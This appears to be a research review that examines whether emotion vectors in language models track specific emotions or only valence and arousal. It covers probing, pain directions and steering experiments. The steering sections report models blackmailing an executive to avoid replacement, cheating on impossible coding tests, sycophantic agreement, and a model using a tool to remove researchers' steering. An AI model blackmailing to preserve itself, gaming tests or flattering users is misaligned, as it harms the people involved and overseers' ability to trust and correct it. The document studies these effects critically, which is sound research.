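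This is weaker evidence against a purely two-dimensional account than it looks, because it uses accuracy to measure distance, and accuracy can't exceed 1. Suppose a model placed 20 emotions at 20 different points on a flat valence–arousal map, with almost no noise. A classifier could separate every pair perfectly, so every distance would be 1. Twenty points that are all equally far apart need 19 dimensions, so the participation ratio would be 19 even though the model used only two.

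The average accuracy in Gemma was above 0.9 at every layer, so the high ratio may largely reflect this ceiling. The Reddit comments were not balanced by topic, and Gemma classified only about 19% of them correctly, so the correctly classified comments that remained were probably unusually clear examples. A participation ratio computed from the vectors themselves, using texts with balanced topics, would be more informative.

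### Comparing emotions that share valence and arousal

A more direct approach is to compare emotions that hardly differ in either property. Llama's own ratings show which ones are suitable:

| Emotion | Valence | Arousal | Distance from fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | −0.70 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Anger | −0.67 | 0.87 | 0.08 |
| Disgust | −0.80 | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Sadness | −0.80 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Joy | 0.90 | 0.87 | 1.60 |

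Anger and disgust are both close to fear here, as anger is on Russell's circle. A study that claims to have found a fear vector should therefore report the vector's AUROC for fearful against angry texts and, separately, for fearful against disgusted texts. An average over many emotions can hide a failure on these two comparisons.

Hollowell's clusters provide some indirect evidence that the vectors represent particular emotions. The 171 vectors fell into ten families, including one of 17 hostile and angry emotions and another of 29 fearful and overwhelmed ones. These two were among the most stable families when Hollowell repeated the clustering, so the vectors probably contain something besides valence and arousal that distinguishes fear from anger. But the token embeddings produce similar families, so the difference could largely be in vocabulary.

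Even a vector that separates fear from anger without relying on vocabulary may track another general property. One candidate is dominance, since angry people typically feel more in control than frightened ones. Hollowell used human ratings that include dominance but left open whether PC3 tracks it.

Research on human brains suggests that emotion representations may encode features other than valence and arousal. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* proposes approach versus avoidance, and whether an emotion is directed at other people. Skerry and Saxe (2015) found that features of the situation predicted brain activity better than valence and arousal did. If language models are similar, the emotion information that remains after controlling for valence and arousal may consist of judgements about the situation, such as whether someone is to blame or whether the danger is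 over.

Some of these judgements, such as apparent threat for fear, are part of what the emotion means. To distinguish fear from low dominance, though, we would also need to compare fear with other low-dominance states, such as helpless grief.

### Partial correlation

Few emotions are as well matched as fear and anger. For the others, researchers can rate each text for valence and arousal and use partial correlation, which measures how closely two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. Let $x$ be the probe's score for a text, $y$ the amount of fear that readers see in it, and $z$ its unpleasantness. Then

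$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{xz}^2)(1 - r_{yz}^2)}}.$$

In this invented example, two probes correlate equally well with fear:

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| Score and fear | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Score and unpleasantness | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Fear and unpleasantness | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Score and fear, with unpleasantness held fixed | 0.09 | 0.40 |

Probe A detects almost nothing about fear beyond unpleasantness, while Probe B detects a good deal more. To hold arousal fixed as well, we can predict each probe's scores and the fear ratings from valence and arousal, then correlate the prediction errors. Valence's distance from neutral should be a third predictor, because the relationship between valence and arousal is V-shaped.

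The same formula would help with the arousal axis in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. The paper makes its valence and arousal axes perpendicular, but words' scores on perpendicular axes can still be correlated. If words' scores on the arousal axis correlated with human valence ratings at −0.5, their correlation of 0.23 with arousal ratings would shrink to 0.11 once valence was held fixed.

Errors in the ratings are a serious problem for this method. Suppose a probe measures arousal perfectly and nothing else, and that fear correlates with true arousal at 0.70. If we knew each text's true arousal, holding it fixed would leave no relationship between the probe and fear. But if random error makes up a fifth of the variance in the arousal ratings, the partial correlation is

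$$\frac{0.70 - 0.894 \times 0.626}{\sqrt{(1 - 0.80)(1 - 0.392)}} \approx 0.40.$$

A pure arousal probe would look as specific to fear as Probe B. Since people agree less about arousal than about valence, a moderate partial correlation is weak evidence unless the ratings are very reliable. Comparing fear with anger depends less on reliable ratings, because it doesn't require a precise adjustment for each text.

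### Pain against its neighbours

Tagliabue and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate one state, pain, from similar states. They wrote 200 short sentences that end in "I feel:" and read the activation at the colon. Half describe physical pain, loss, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, or repeated failure. The other half are controls, 20 from each of the five groups mentioned earlier, which include fear and neutral facts. The pain direction is the average activation over the pain sentences minus the average over the controls, after cleaning.

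They also wrote separate control sets that weren't used to build the direction. Different controls address different explanations:

| Pain compared with | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Intense positive experiences | arousal alone |
| Sadness without injury | unpleasantness alone |
| Fear | unpleasantness and arousal together |
| Injury without felt pain | injury |

On held-out sentences in natural wording, the AUROC for pain against the five original control groups pooled together ranged from 0.91 to 1.00 across the 25 models, with a median of 0.98. The groups are equally large, so the pooled AUROC is roughly the average of the five separate ones, and we can estimate a minimum for fear. Even if the other four were perfect, the AUROC for fear would have to be about 0.90 for the average to reach 0.98. Valence and arousal alone could hardly produce that if the fear sentences are about as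 unpleasant and intense as the painful ones. In the weakest model, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 0.55.

Painless injuries scored highest among the controls, between −0.4 and 0.3 in standardised units, compared with 0.7 to 0.9 for pain. Sadness scored lower than painless injuries. The direction therefore responds somewhat to injury, but much more to felt pain.

### Why the similarity to fear depends on the baseline

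How similar the pain direction was to the directions for other emotions depended on how the researchers built them. Its average cosine similarity was only 0.12 with the fear direction and 0.21 with the direction for other negative emotions, which makes pain look almost unrelated to either. When the researchers built all the directions by subtracting neutral sentences instead, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77.

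Suppose, for example, that activations have three coordinates: one for unpleasantness, one for what is specific to pain, and one for what is specific to fear. Pain is (1, 1, 0), fear is (1, 0, 1), and neutral text is (0, 0, 0).

| Baseline for pain | Pain direction | Cosine with fear minus neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | (1, 1, 0) | 0.5 |
| Average of fear and neutral text | (0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 |

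Including fear in the baseline removes half of the unpleasantness from the pain direction and gives it a negative fear component. The similarity falls to zero even though the activations are the same. The actual direction also seems to have a negative fear component, since it makes words such as "fear" and "concern" less likely. A sentence may therefore score high on it partly because it isn't fearful.

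The neutral baseline better shows how much the states have in common. A cosine similarity of 0.77 means that about 60% of the pain direction's squared length lies along the direction for other negative emotions. The other 40% or so is whatever distinguishes pain from those emotions. That is a substantial share, but much less than a similarity of 0.21 would imply.

The pain direction's similarity to sadness was 0.38, the highest for any of the negative controls under the original recipe. It isn't comparable with 0.12 and 0.21, because the baseline contained sentences for fear and other negative emotions but none for sadness. The similarity to sadness could easily be even higher with a neutral baseline.

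A follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), compared the pain direction in Llama-3.1-8B with several other directions. Its cosine similarity with the joy direction was 0.24, and with the anger direction 0.16. Calm had a similarity of 0.00, and three unemotional topics (ocean, bread and music) reached no more than 0.03. A direction that mainly measured unpleasantness should point away from joy, so the positive similarity with joy counts against that explanation. The similarity was higher for joy and anger than for calm, which is less arousing, so the pain direction may still contain a little arousal.

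### A user with a kidney stone

The researchers also measured the pain direction in 420 short conversations, just before the model's reply. The average score was 0.43 when the user mistreated the model, −0.35 in neutral conversations and −0.60 when the user was suffering. Conversations about the user's physical pain, such as a migraine or a kidney stone, scored lowest of all 21 categories, at −1.43. The fear direction, by contrast, scored higher when the user was suffering than when the user mistreated the model.

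Someone else's pain doesn't activate the "pain" direction. This is hard to explain by valence and arousal, because a kidney stone is both extremely unpleasant and intense, but it also makes "pain" an odd label. Tagliabue and colleagues argue that the direction represents pain as something that happens to oneself, which would explain the result. They acknowledge that this test can't distinguish the model's own pain from the speaker's. The score may also be lower because the model is about to write a sympathetic reply.

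The direction may instead mostly represent rejection and low self-worth. The highest-scoring categories were gaslighting and repeated rejection of the model's work, and the direction promotes words such as "shame", "worthless" and "rejected".

Part of the effect may come from addressing the model personally. Kind messages written in the style of the gaslighting ones scored −0.03, which is 0.32 above the neutral conversations. Mistreatment scored 0.78 above them, so personal address could account for about 40% of that difference. When users directed the same insults at themselves, the pain direction rose only about half as far above neutral, so both the target and the wording of the insults matter.

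### What word vectors reproduce

Barenholtz's static word vectors separated pain from the controls with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88. They also reproduced the change in similarity to fear and other negative emotions when the baseline changed. That change follows from the subtraction and would occur with any reasonable representation of the sentences.

The word vectors even passed the test with painless injuries, which scored between −0.07 and −0.67, compared with about 0.7 for pain. This separation is at least as clear as in the language models. The sentences explicitly describe the person as feeling no pain, so their wording is enough to identify the injuries as painless. A harder test would use sentences that only imply numbness, such as one about someone who notices a cut when they see blood on the floor.

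The language models did better than word vectors at separating pain from intense positive experiences, as mentioned earlier, and on two further tests. Tagliabue and colleagues built the pain direction twice, once from natural sentences and once from sentences that followed a rigid template. The two directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.61 in the language models, but only 0.14 to 0.30 in four sets of word vectors. In the conversations, mistreatment of the model scored 1.03 higher than the user's suffering in the language models, while the difference in the word vectors ranged from −0.44 to 0.30.

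Barenholtz also lists the pain direction's overlap with sadness among the results where language models go further than word vectors, in which the overlap was only 0.10 to 0.19. But a larger overlap with sadness makes the direction less specific to pain.

We most need to compare pain with each of its neighbours separately. The pooled AUROC includes neutral facts and harmless sensations, which even a crude valence detector could tell apart from pain. Reporting results for fear and sadness, each on its own, for both language models and word vectors would show how much the language models add over word vectors where valence and arousal are least useful for identifying pain.

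## What steering with an emotion vector shows

Unlike probing, steering can show that a direction affects the output. But steering adds the whole vector, with whatever valence, arousal, topic and vocabulary it contains, and any of these could produce the effect.

Let $B$ be some measurable behaviour, such as the log odds of one answer over another, and let $g$ list how strongly $B$ depends on each coordinate of the activation. For a small strength $\alpha$, adding $\alpha v_e$ changes $B$ by about

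$$\Delta B \approx \alpha\, g \cdot v_e = \alpha\big(V_e\, g\cdot a_V + A_e\, g\cdot a_A + g\cdot \tau_e + g\cdot u_e\big).$$

In the additive model, the vector is the sum of four terms: the gaps in valence ($V_e$) and arousal ($A_e$), leftover topic, events and vocabulary ($\tau_e$), and whatever is specific to the emotion ($u_e$). An experiment with one vector measures only their combined effect. Repeating it makes that measurement more precise but doesn't separate the terms. Separating them requires other vectors that contain the same terms in different proportions.

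Steering gives some evidence that the vectors contain more than valence and arousal. When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude's replies to "How does he feel?", they also measured the probability of each emotion word. Each vector made its own word more likely, while the other words generally became less likely. If the "afraid" vector contained only valence and arousal, it should also make "angry" more likely, since both emotions are unpleasant and high in arousal. The vectors therefore contain something that distinguishes the emotion words, but a different part of the vector could be responsible when steering changes a decision.

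### Preferences between activities

The same researchers wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people. They asked Claude to choose one activity from every pair, with each pair shown in both orders, and converted the choices into Elo scores, as in chess ratings. They then measured how active each emotion vector was while Claude read about each activity. Activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with Elo score at 0.71, and activation along the "hostile" vector at −0.74.

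They then steered the tokens of half the activities, one vector at a time, and left the other half unsteered. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons would win 77% of them with "blissful" and 15% with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors in the experiment, the effect of steering correlated at 0.85 with how well the vector's activation had predicted preference.

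This is good evidence that the vectors affect Claude's stated preferences, but valence alone would predict the same pattern. Suppose Claude prefers activities purely according to how pleasant it represents them as being. Let each emotion vector have length 1 and extend $V_e$ along the valence direction, with the rest at right angles to it. If the activities vary equally and independently in every direction, then

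$$\text{correlation with preference} = V_e, \qquad \text{steering effect} = k\,V_e,$$

where $k$ is the same for every vector. The two columns of numbers then correlate at exactly 1, although nothing specific to bliss or hostility has any effect. Add some noise, and 0.85 is unsurprising. The researchers also chose the 35 vectors to include both positive and negative correlations with preference, and a wide range makes a high correlation easier to get.

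In the two published examples, the effect of steering isn't strictly proportional to the correlation. If "blissful" gains 212 points at a correlation of 0.71, "hostile" should lose about 221 at −0.74, but it lost 303. Something about hostility besides its unpleasantness may matter. The gap could also arise because any steering makes an activity about 40 points less attractive, which would put both figures on one straight line. A line can be drawn through any two points, so this is only a possibility, but steering with random vectors would measure any such general penalty.

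Topic could also contribute. Some of the least preferred activities involve harming people, and many stories about hostile characters presumably do too. A vector for harm would correlate negatively with preference and lower it when added.

One way to separate these explanations is to use human valence ratings for the 35 emotions to calculate the partial correlation between the two columns with valence held fixed. If valence correlates with both columns at 0.9, the correlation of 0.85 falls to 0.21. If it correlates with both at 0.8, the partial correlation is 0.58, and something besides valence would have to explain it. Repeating the calculation with only the unpleasant emotions would also help, since "hostile", "afraid" and "sad" should have similar effects if only unpleasantness matters.

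A 2026 audit found that models' political answers shifted with the valence of the emotion. Before attributing such a shift to anger or fear in particular, we would need to see emotions with the same valence produce different effects.

### "Desperate" and "calm"

The best-known steering results concern misaligned behaviour. In one scenario, Claude plays an email assistant that learns that a company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair, and it can respond with blackmail. The researchers used an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version too often recognised the scenario as a test. In another set of experiments, Claude must write code to pass impossible tests, and can either admit failure or cheat.

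These are the rates in one version of the blackmail scenario and on one coding task, with a steering strength of 0.05:

| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Toward "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Toward "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5% with strong steering away from "desperate" to about 70% with strong steering toward it. For "calm", the rate fell from about 65% with strong steering away to about 10% with strong steering toward it.

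These are large effects, but "desperate" and "calm" are a poor pair for finding their cause. Desperation is unpleasant and agitated, while calm is pleasant and quiet, so either unpleasantness alone or agitation alone could produce the results in the table.

Other vectors are more informative. Steering toward "happy" and steering toward "sad" both reduced blackmail, and Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that valence alone is not sufficient to drive it. That follows if the effect of valence is roughly linear. It doesn't exclude a mixture of valence and arousal, however. With the values from Russell's circle, suppose the effect on blackmail is arousal minus 0.3 times valence:

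| Vector | Valence | Arousal | Predicted effect | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 0.99 | 0.14 | −0.16 | less blackmail |
| sad | −0.89 | −0.46 | −0.19 | less blackmail |
| calm | 0.72 | −0.69 | −0.91 | less blackmail |

Any valence weight between 0.15 and 0.51 gives the right sign for all three. The formula also predicts that an agitated, unpleasant emotion like desperation will increase blackmail.

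Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning became confident and showed few moral reservations. Nervousness is unpleasant and agitated, like desperation, so if only valence and arousal mattered, steering away from it should have reduced blackmail, as steering away from "desperate" did. This is probably the best evidence in the study that the vectors affect behaviour through something more specific than valence and arousal. Nervousness may include hesitation, for example, and a model that hesitates less may act more readily.

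Steering toward "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which blackmail declined. At 0.1, the model exposed the affair to the whole company, so it no longer had a secret to threaten to reveal. Strong steering away from "calm" often had the same result. A falling blackmail rate can therefore hide behaviour that is just as bad, so we can't judge an emotion's effect from one category of outcome.

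The stories used to derive the vectors suggest another possible cause. In one "desperate" story, a man keeps approaching a woman after a lawyer warns him he will be arrested. In another, a researcher who is losing his project sends copies of his work to his personal email. The "calm" stories include a basketball player who accepts a new position without complaint and a man who decides he is fine with his party being cancelled. The vectors may partly represent whether someone accepts a setback, and both tests present the model with a setback and a dishonest way around it.

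Although acceptance may be part of being calm, the meaning of desperation doesn't include breaking rules. A desperate patient can wait their turn, and an embezzler can be calm. We could extract new vectors from stories in which calm and desperate characters break rules equally often, then repeat the tests. If steering with the new "desperate" vector still increased cheating, a difference in how often the characters broke rules couldn't explain it.

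The two interventions changed the cheating rate by similar amounts but affected the text differently. In the published coding example, steering toward "desperate" led the model to cheat without any visible emotion in the text. Steering away from "calm" produced capital letters, interrupted sentences and an explicit question about whether the model was supposed to cheat.

Valence is a simpler explanation for the results on sycophancy, which is inappropriate agreement with the user. Steering toward "happy", "loving" or "calm", which are all pleasant but differ in arousal, increased sycophancy. Steering away from them made the model less sycophantic and harsher. In one example, where a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, the unsteered model politely disagreed, while the model steered toward "loving" suggested that the user might have extraordinary intuition. Affection could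 have a specific effect, but "calm" produced a similar result, so pleasantness is at least as plausible an explanation.

### Steering along valence and arousal

Another approach is to steer with valence and arousal directly. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* did this with the axes it had fitted to models' own ratings of emotions. In Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers steered the answers to 130 neutral prompts, then used a separate model to rate the text's valence and arousal on scales from 1 to 5. At the greatest strength, the ratings changed as follows:

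| Steering toward | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| high arousal | negligible | +0.50 |
| low arousal | negligible | −0.16 |

The valence and arousal axes are at right angles, yet steering toward positive valence increased arousal almost as much as steering toward arousal did. The researchers attribute this to the V-shaped relationship between valence and arousal in language. Steering valence can therefore change arousal even when the two axes are perpendicular, because the model may write more intensely whenever it writes more positively or negatively. Anyone who steers with valence should also rate the arousal of the output.

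Steering also changed how often the model refused requests and how often it agreed with a user's stated opinion. Steering along the arousal axis had fairly consistent effects in both directions, with higher arousal leading to fewer refusals and more agreement. The effects of valence varied more between tests. Steering with nine random directions had little effect.

The researchers describe three of the random directions as lying in the plane, presumably the plane of valence and arousal. This is puzzling because every direction in that plane mixes the two axes, so at least some of the three should have shifted refusals.

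The sycophancy results also seem to conflict with those for Claude, in which steering with "calm" increased sycophancy. The models differ, and so do the tests, since Llama chose between fixed answers and Claude wrote free replies. "Calm" also combines pleasantness with low arousal, and the pleasantness might have the larger effect. Steering Claude with "excited" and "serene", which are both pleasant but differ in arousal, would test this more directly.

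### An explanation through particular words

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* proposes that steering with a direction fitted to emotions affects refusals by changing the probabilities of particular words, a mechanism it calls lexical mediation. Refusals tend to contain words such as "sorry", while compliant answers often start with words such as "sure" or "here". If these words differ in valence and arousal, steering will make one group more likely, and the rest of the answer will tend to follow from its first words.

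The mechanism is easy to write down for the last layer. The model scores each possible next token $w$ by multiplying the activation with an output vector $u_w$. Ignoring a normalisation step, adding $\alpha v$ changes the log odds between two tokens by

$$\Delta \log \frac{P(w_1)}{P(w_2)} = \alpha\, v \cdot (u_{w_1} - u_{w_2}).$$

If the output vector for "sure" lies further along $v$ than the one for "sorry", steering makes "sure" more likely. This explanation doesn't require the model to represent itself or anyone else as being in an emotional state.

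To test the proposal, the researchers identified 21 tokens typical of refusing or complying and froze the model's scores for them at the values from the start of the reply. This greatly reduced refusals even without steering. Freezing the scores for 21 random tokens had no effect, so the identified tokens matter for refusing.

The researchers' figures don't support their conclusion that the effect of steering collapses when the tokens are frozen. Mild steering toward low arousal raised the refusal rate by 3.5 percentage points normally and by 18 points with the tokens frozen. The first increase may be smaller because the model already refused most of these requests. The frozen scores may also have included the effect of steering on the first token. The test therefore doesn't establish how much of the effect depends on these words.

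On average, the compliance tokens are 0.023 further along the valence axis than the refusal tokens, but only about 0.007 further along the arousal axis. The equation therefore predicts that valence has about three times as much direct influence on the choice between them, but in the experiments arousal had the more consistent effect. The researchers say that steering may also act through planning or attention, and something of that kind seems necessary to explain the stronger role of arousal.

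Emotion vectors in general could still plausibly change behavior through the words they make more likely. Claude's "desperate" vector makes "urgent" more likely, and a model that has written "urgent" may go on to act urgently. The coding example without visible emotion suggests that steering can change behavior without emotion words, although less obvious changes in wording could have the same effect.

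### What each control direction excludes

A control direction is a second vector, added at the same strength, that contains some of the ingredients of the first. Each kind answers a different objection:

| Control direction | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random vector of equal size | any disturbance of that size has the effect | valence, arousal, topic, vocabulary |
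| Unrelated concept | any meaningful direction has the effect | valence, arousal, topic, vocabulary |
| The same vector reversed | disruption that is the same in both directions | everything in the vector |
| Emotion with opposite valence and similar arousal | arousal alone | valence, or valence combined with arousal |
| Another emotion with the same valence and arousal | valence and arousal | events, vocabulary, dominance |

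Random vectors are the most common control and the easiest for an emotion vector to outperform. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.016 with any given direction, so it contains almost no valence, arousal or topic. If steering with "afraid" has an effect and steering with random vectors doesn't, that shows the direction matters, but an "unpleasant" vector would pass the same test.

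Vectors for unrelated concepts are a somewhat stricter control than random vectors because the model has learned to use those concepts. A vector for "indoors" may change the output coherently, while a random vector may have little effect on the later layers. The researcher should confirm that the concept vector works, for example by asking the steered model whether it is indoors. Otherwise a null result might only mean that the control was weak.

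Reversing the vector separates effects that change sign from those that don't. If steering by $+v$ changes a score by $E_+$ and steering by $-v$ changes it by $E_-$, then $(E_+ - E_-)/2$ is the part that depends on the sign and $(E_+ + E_-)/2$ is the part that doesn't. If steering in either direction tends to lower an option's score, that would appear in the second part. But reversing the "afraid" vector reverses its unpleasantness, arousal and topic along with its fear, so even an effect that reverses exactly can't show which of them matters.

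Comparing the effects of steering with fear and anger vectors is the most direct way to control for valence and arousal. If the two vectors point in similar directions, steering with their difference may be more informative, although the effect could then come from subtracting anger rather than adding fear. Steering away from "nervous" and steering away from "desperate" have opposite effects, which provides an informal version of this comparison. A planned version would first match the emotions on human ratings of valence and arousal.

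None of these directions controls for topic. To do that, we could extract a vector from calm descriptions of the events in the fearful stories, such as burglaries and medical emergencies, and steer with it at the same strength. If this vector had the same effect as the "afraid" vector, the label "afraid" would be doubtful.

### Choices with the same visible text

Berg and Kaiser used several of these controls in an experiment that also addresses the word explanation. They told a model that it was in one of two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", and asked it to describe its experience there. They steered the model with a valence vector during its visits to one of the zones. After six visits to each, the model chose which zone to continue in, with the steering switched off.

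Steering changed the descriptions, so the model could have chosen a zone just because its description was nicer. In a version designed to rule this out, the model wrote all the descriptions without steering. The researchers then ran the finished conversation through the model again and steered only while it processed the text about one zone.

Steering can affect a later choice because a transformer stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each token at every layer, and uses them through attention when it processes later tokens. The text was identical in all conditions, so only the stored vectors could carry information about the steering. In one published session, the log odds in favour of the steered zone were 1.78 without steering and 3.53 with it. The difference of 1.75 multiplies the odds by nearly six.

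The effect was clear in five of the seven models, all except Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-27B. It grew with steering strength, and negative steering shifted the choice the other way. When the models were asked which zone to avoid, the effect reversed in all five. In all seven models, a measure that combined both questions gave a larger effect for valence than for any of 24 random directions, which would happen by chance only 4% of the time in any one model. However, the result for Qwen3-32B came entirely from the "avoid" question, and Gemma's effect shrank at the greatest strengths.

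The researchers also steered with directions for indoors or outdoors, large or small, and fast or slow. These had smaller effects than valence in the five models. Some shifted the choice the same way whether added or subtracted, which suggests a general preference against steering. In a separate check, these directions mostly changed the model's answers about its surroundings as intended, so they were reasonable controls.

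The design rules out differences in visible words as the basis for the model's choice. However, the hidden vectors could still carry an association with pleasant words, which the model could use when choosing.

Arousal also remains a possible explanation. The positive passages used to build the vector describe contentment, absorption in a task, relief and serenity, which are mostly calm. The negative ones describe distress, frustration, weariness and dread, which are all fairly agitated except weariness. The vector could therefore partly represent the difference between agitation and calm. The fast-or-slow direction is the closest control for this, but pace isn't the same as arousal, since someone can be terrified while sitting still.

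The existing passages would allow a better test. Serenity minus distress and absorption minus weariness both go from unpleasant to pleasant, but arousal falls in the first and probably rises in the second. If both shifted the choice toward the steered zone, arousal couldn't explain the effect.

The positive and negative passages also differ in how well things are going. In the positive passages, code compiles at the first attempt and a scan comes back clear, while in the negative ones, logins fail repeatedly and sauce burns. Success often causes pleasant feelings but isn't itself a feeling, so the vector might mark a zone as a place where things go well.

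Other results also fit the idea that the vector assigns a value to the place. Berg and Kaiser tested three models on a version of the visits in which someone called Maya experienced the zones. Steering on her visits affected the models' choices about as much as steering on the models' own visits. Steering also affected predictions about a person who had never visited either zone. The effect therefore doesn't depend on the model representing the feeling as its own.

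The same direction can also have very different effects at different stages of training. In the base version of OLMo-2-32B, the hidden valence had almost no influence on choices. The influence was still small after training on example answers, and most of it appeared when the developers trained the model on preferences between answers. Yet the valence vectors from all the stages were almost identical, with cosine similarities of at least 0.995. In the first equation, $v$ stayed almost the same while $g$ changed. We therefore can't infer how a model uses a valence direction just from finding one.

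Che and Li's objection to strong steering may apply here, because at full strength Berg and Kaiser added vectors 15 to 70% as long as a typical activation, depending on the model. In three models they also steered more weakly, down to one thirty-second of full strength, and could still detect the effect. This makes it less likely that the result is an artefact of extreme activations, at least in those models.

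In a last experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove the researchers' steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under full negative steering, compared with about 7% for random directions and 4 to 5% for positive steering. This is good evidence that the negative vector has a specific effect, but the researchers didn't hold the text fixed. The same doubt about arousal also applies, since the model might be removing agitation rather than unpleasantness.

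### Fear and unsafe buildings

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) comes closer to testing a particular emotion. Zhou steered a model that reads images and text while it assessed earthquake damage, classifying buildings as safe to enter, restricted or unsafe. Zhou hypothesized that fear would make the model more cautious, as it often makes people. The fear vector was computed by subtracting the model's representations of neutral photographs from those of frightening ones. To keep the vector from encoding building damage, Zhou first removed photographs of disasters, construction sites and similar subjects.

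The test set contained 65 buildings, of which 37 were unsafe. Without steering, the model identified 10 of the unsafe buildings and raised no false alarms. With the fear vector added, it identified 28 but also classified 10 safe buildings as unsafe. With the vector subtracted, it classified no buildings as unsafe.

To find out whether the model had become better at recognising damage or just readier to report it, Zhou used signal detection theory. With $H$ the share of unsafe buildings correctly identified, $F$ the share of other buildings wrongly classified as unsafe, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve,

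$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big].$$

$d'$ measures how well the model separates the two groups, and $c$ measures how much evidence it requires before it reports danger. Fear steering made the model report danger much more readily ($c$ fell from 1.35 to −0.16) but distinguish unsafe buildings from safe ones less well ($d'$ fell from 1.52 to 1.03).

Adding the fear vector raised the share of unsafe buildings identified by 49 percentage points. A random vector of equal size raised it by 5 and a happiness vector by 3, and neither change was statistically significant. But the random vector did lower $c$ by 0.45. Fear lowered $c$ by 1.52 when added and raised it by 0.81 when subtracted. Averaging these two changes gives about −0.35 for the part that doesn't depend on the sign, so some of the shift may be a general effect of disturbing the model. This split is only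 approximate, because subtracting fear reduced the "unsafe" classifications to zero, where they could fall no further.

The happiness control is useful because the happy photographs were almost as arousing as the frightening ones, with average ratings of 3.18 and 3.41 on a scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.81 for neutral photographs. If arousal alone explained the effect, happiness should have worked nearly as well as fear, but it did not.

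But a combination of valence and arousal could explain both results. With fear steering, the model identified 18 more unsafe buildings. Suppose nine of these come from fear's unpleasantness and nine from its arousal. Happiness has similar arousal and the opposite valence, so its arousal would add nine buildings and its valence would subtract nine, for a net change of zero. The observed change was one building. The happiness result therefore doesn't rule out strong effects of valence and arousal that cancel each other.

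Zhou meant to use the sadness vector as the control for negative valence, but no strength of it was usable. When Zhou tested positive strengths on emotional photographs, the model answered "sadness" to nearly everything. Zhou acknowledges that the study therefore can't fully separate fear from unpleasantness.

The sadness photographs were also slightly more arousing than the frightening ones, at 3.75, although Zhou had expected the reverse. Zhou treats this as a limitation because the comparison could no longer separate high from low arousal. But the similar arousal would have helped test whether the effect is specific to fear. The average valence was also similar, at −1.82 for fear and −2.16 for sadness. If the sadness vector had worked, it would have been close to the control we most need, an emotion with about the same valence and arousal as fear.

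Even with that control, the vector might represent danger rather than fear. The frightening photographs presumably show threats as well as frightened people, and a vector for threat would also make the model more likely to call a building unsafe. As with the Tylenol prompts, a test would need cases where people fear something harmless and cases where people in danger are calm.

Adding the vector and subtracting it both increased the severity of the damage in the model's written reports, but they moved the final classifications in opposite directions, so the vector did more than make the model describe more damage. Nearly all the effect on the classifications came from steering while the model described the photographs. Steering only during the later decision, with the description held fixed, produced about 6% of it. In Berg and Kaiser's result, by contrast, steering changed the choice without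 changing the text, so a way of steering that works in one task may not work in another.

Zhou also found 256 coordinates that the model needed to recognise fear in photographs. Switching them off made the model worse at recognising fear but hardly affected its recognition of the other emotions. Neither switching them off nor amplifying them had much effect on the building decisions. A vector for an emotion may therefore change behaviour through different parts of the model from those that identify the emotion.

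### A direction from maze runs

All the vectors discussed so far come from emotional texts or images, or from ratings of emotion words. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (*How's it going?*, 2026) avoided this source of confounds by taking a direction from rewarded and punished runs through a maze. According to Berg and Kaiser, the direction aligned with positive and negative emotion concepts and tracked whether the model was achieving its goal. Steering with it affected behaviour such as backtracking.

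This direction was not built from emotional stories, so their settings and stock phrases can't explain its effects. Its alignment with emotion concepts is better evidence for a general valence direction than another set of stories would be. But rewarded and punished runs also differ in success, and the direction may align with emotion concepts because pleasant emotions usually accompany success. Backtracking is also a sensible response to a wrong turn, whether or not the model represents the situation as unpleasant.

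We could separate success from pleasantness by measuring the direction on texts that have one without the other, such as one about a man who is relieved to fail an interview for a job he didn't want, or a woman who wins a lawsuit and feels miserable about it. We could also replace the valence vector with the maze direction in the fixed-text zone experiment. If this shifted the choices in the same way, the vocabulary of the emotional passages would probably not explain Berg and Kaiser's result, but success still could.
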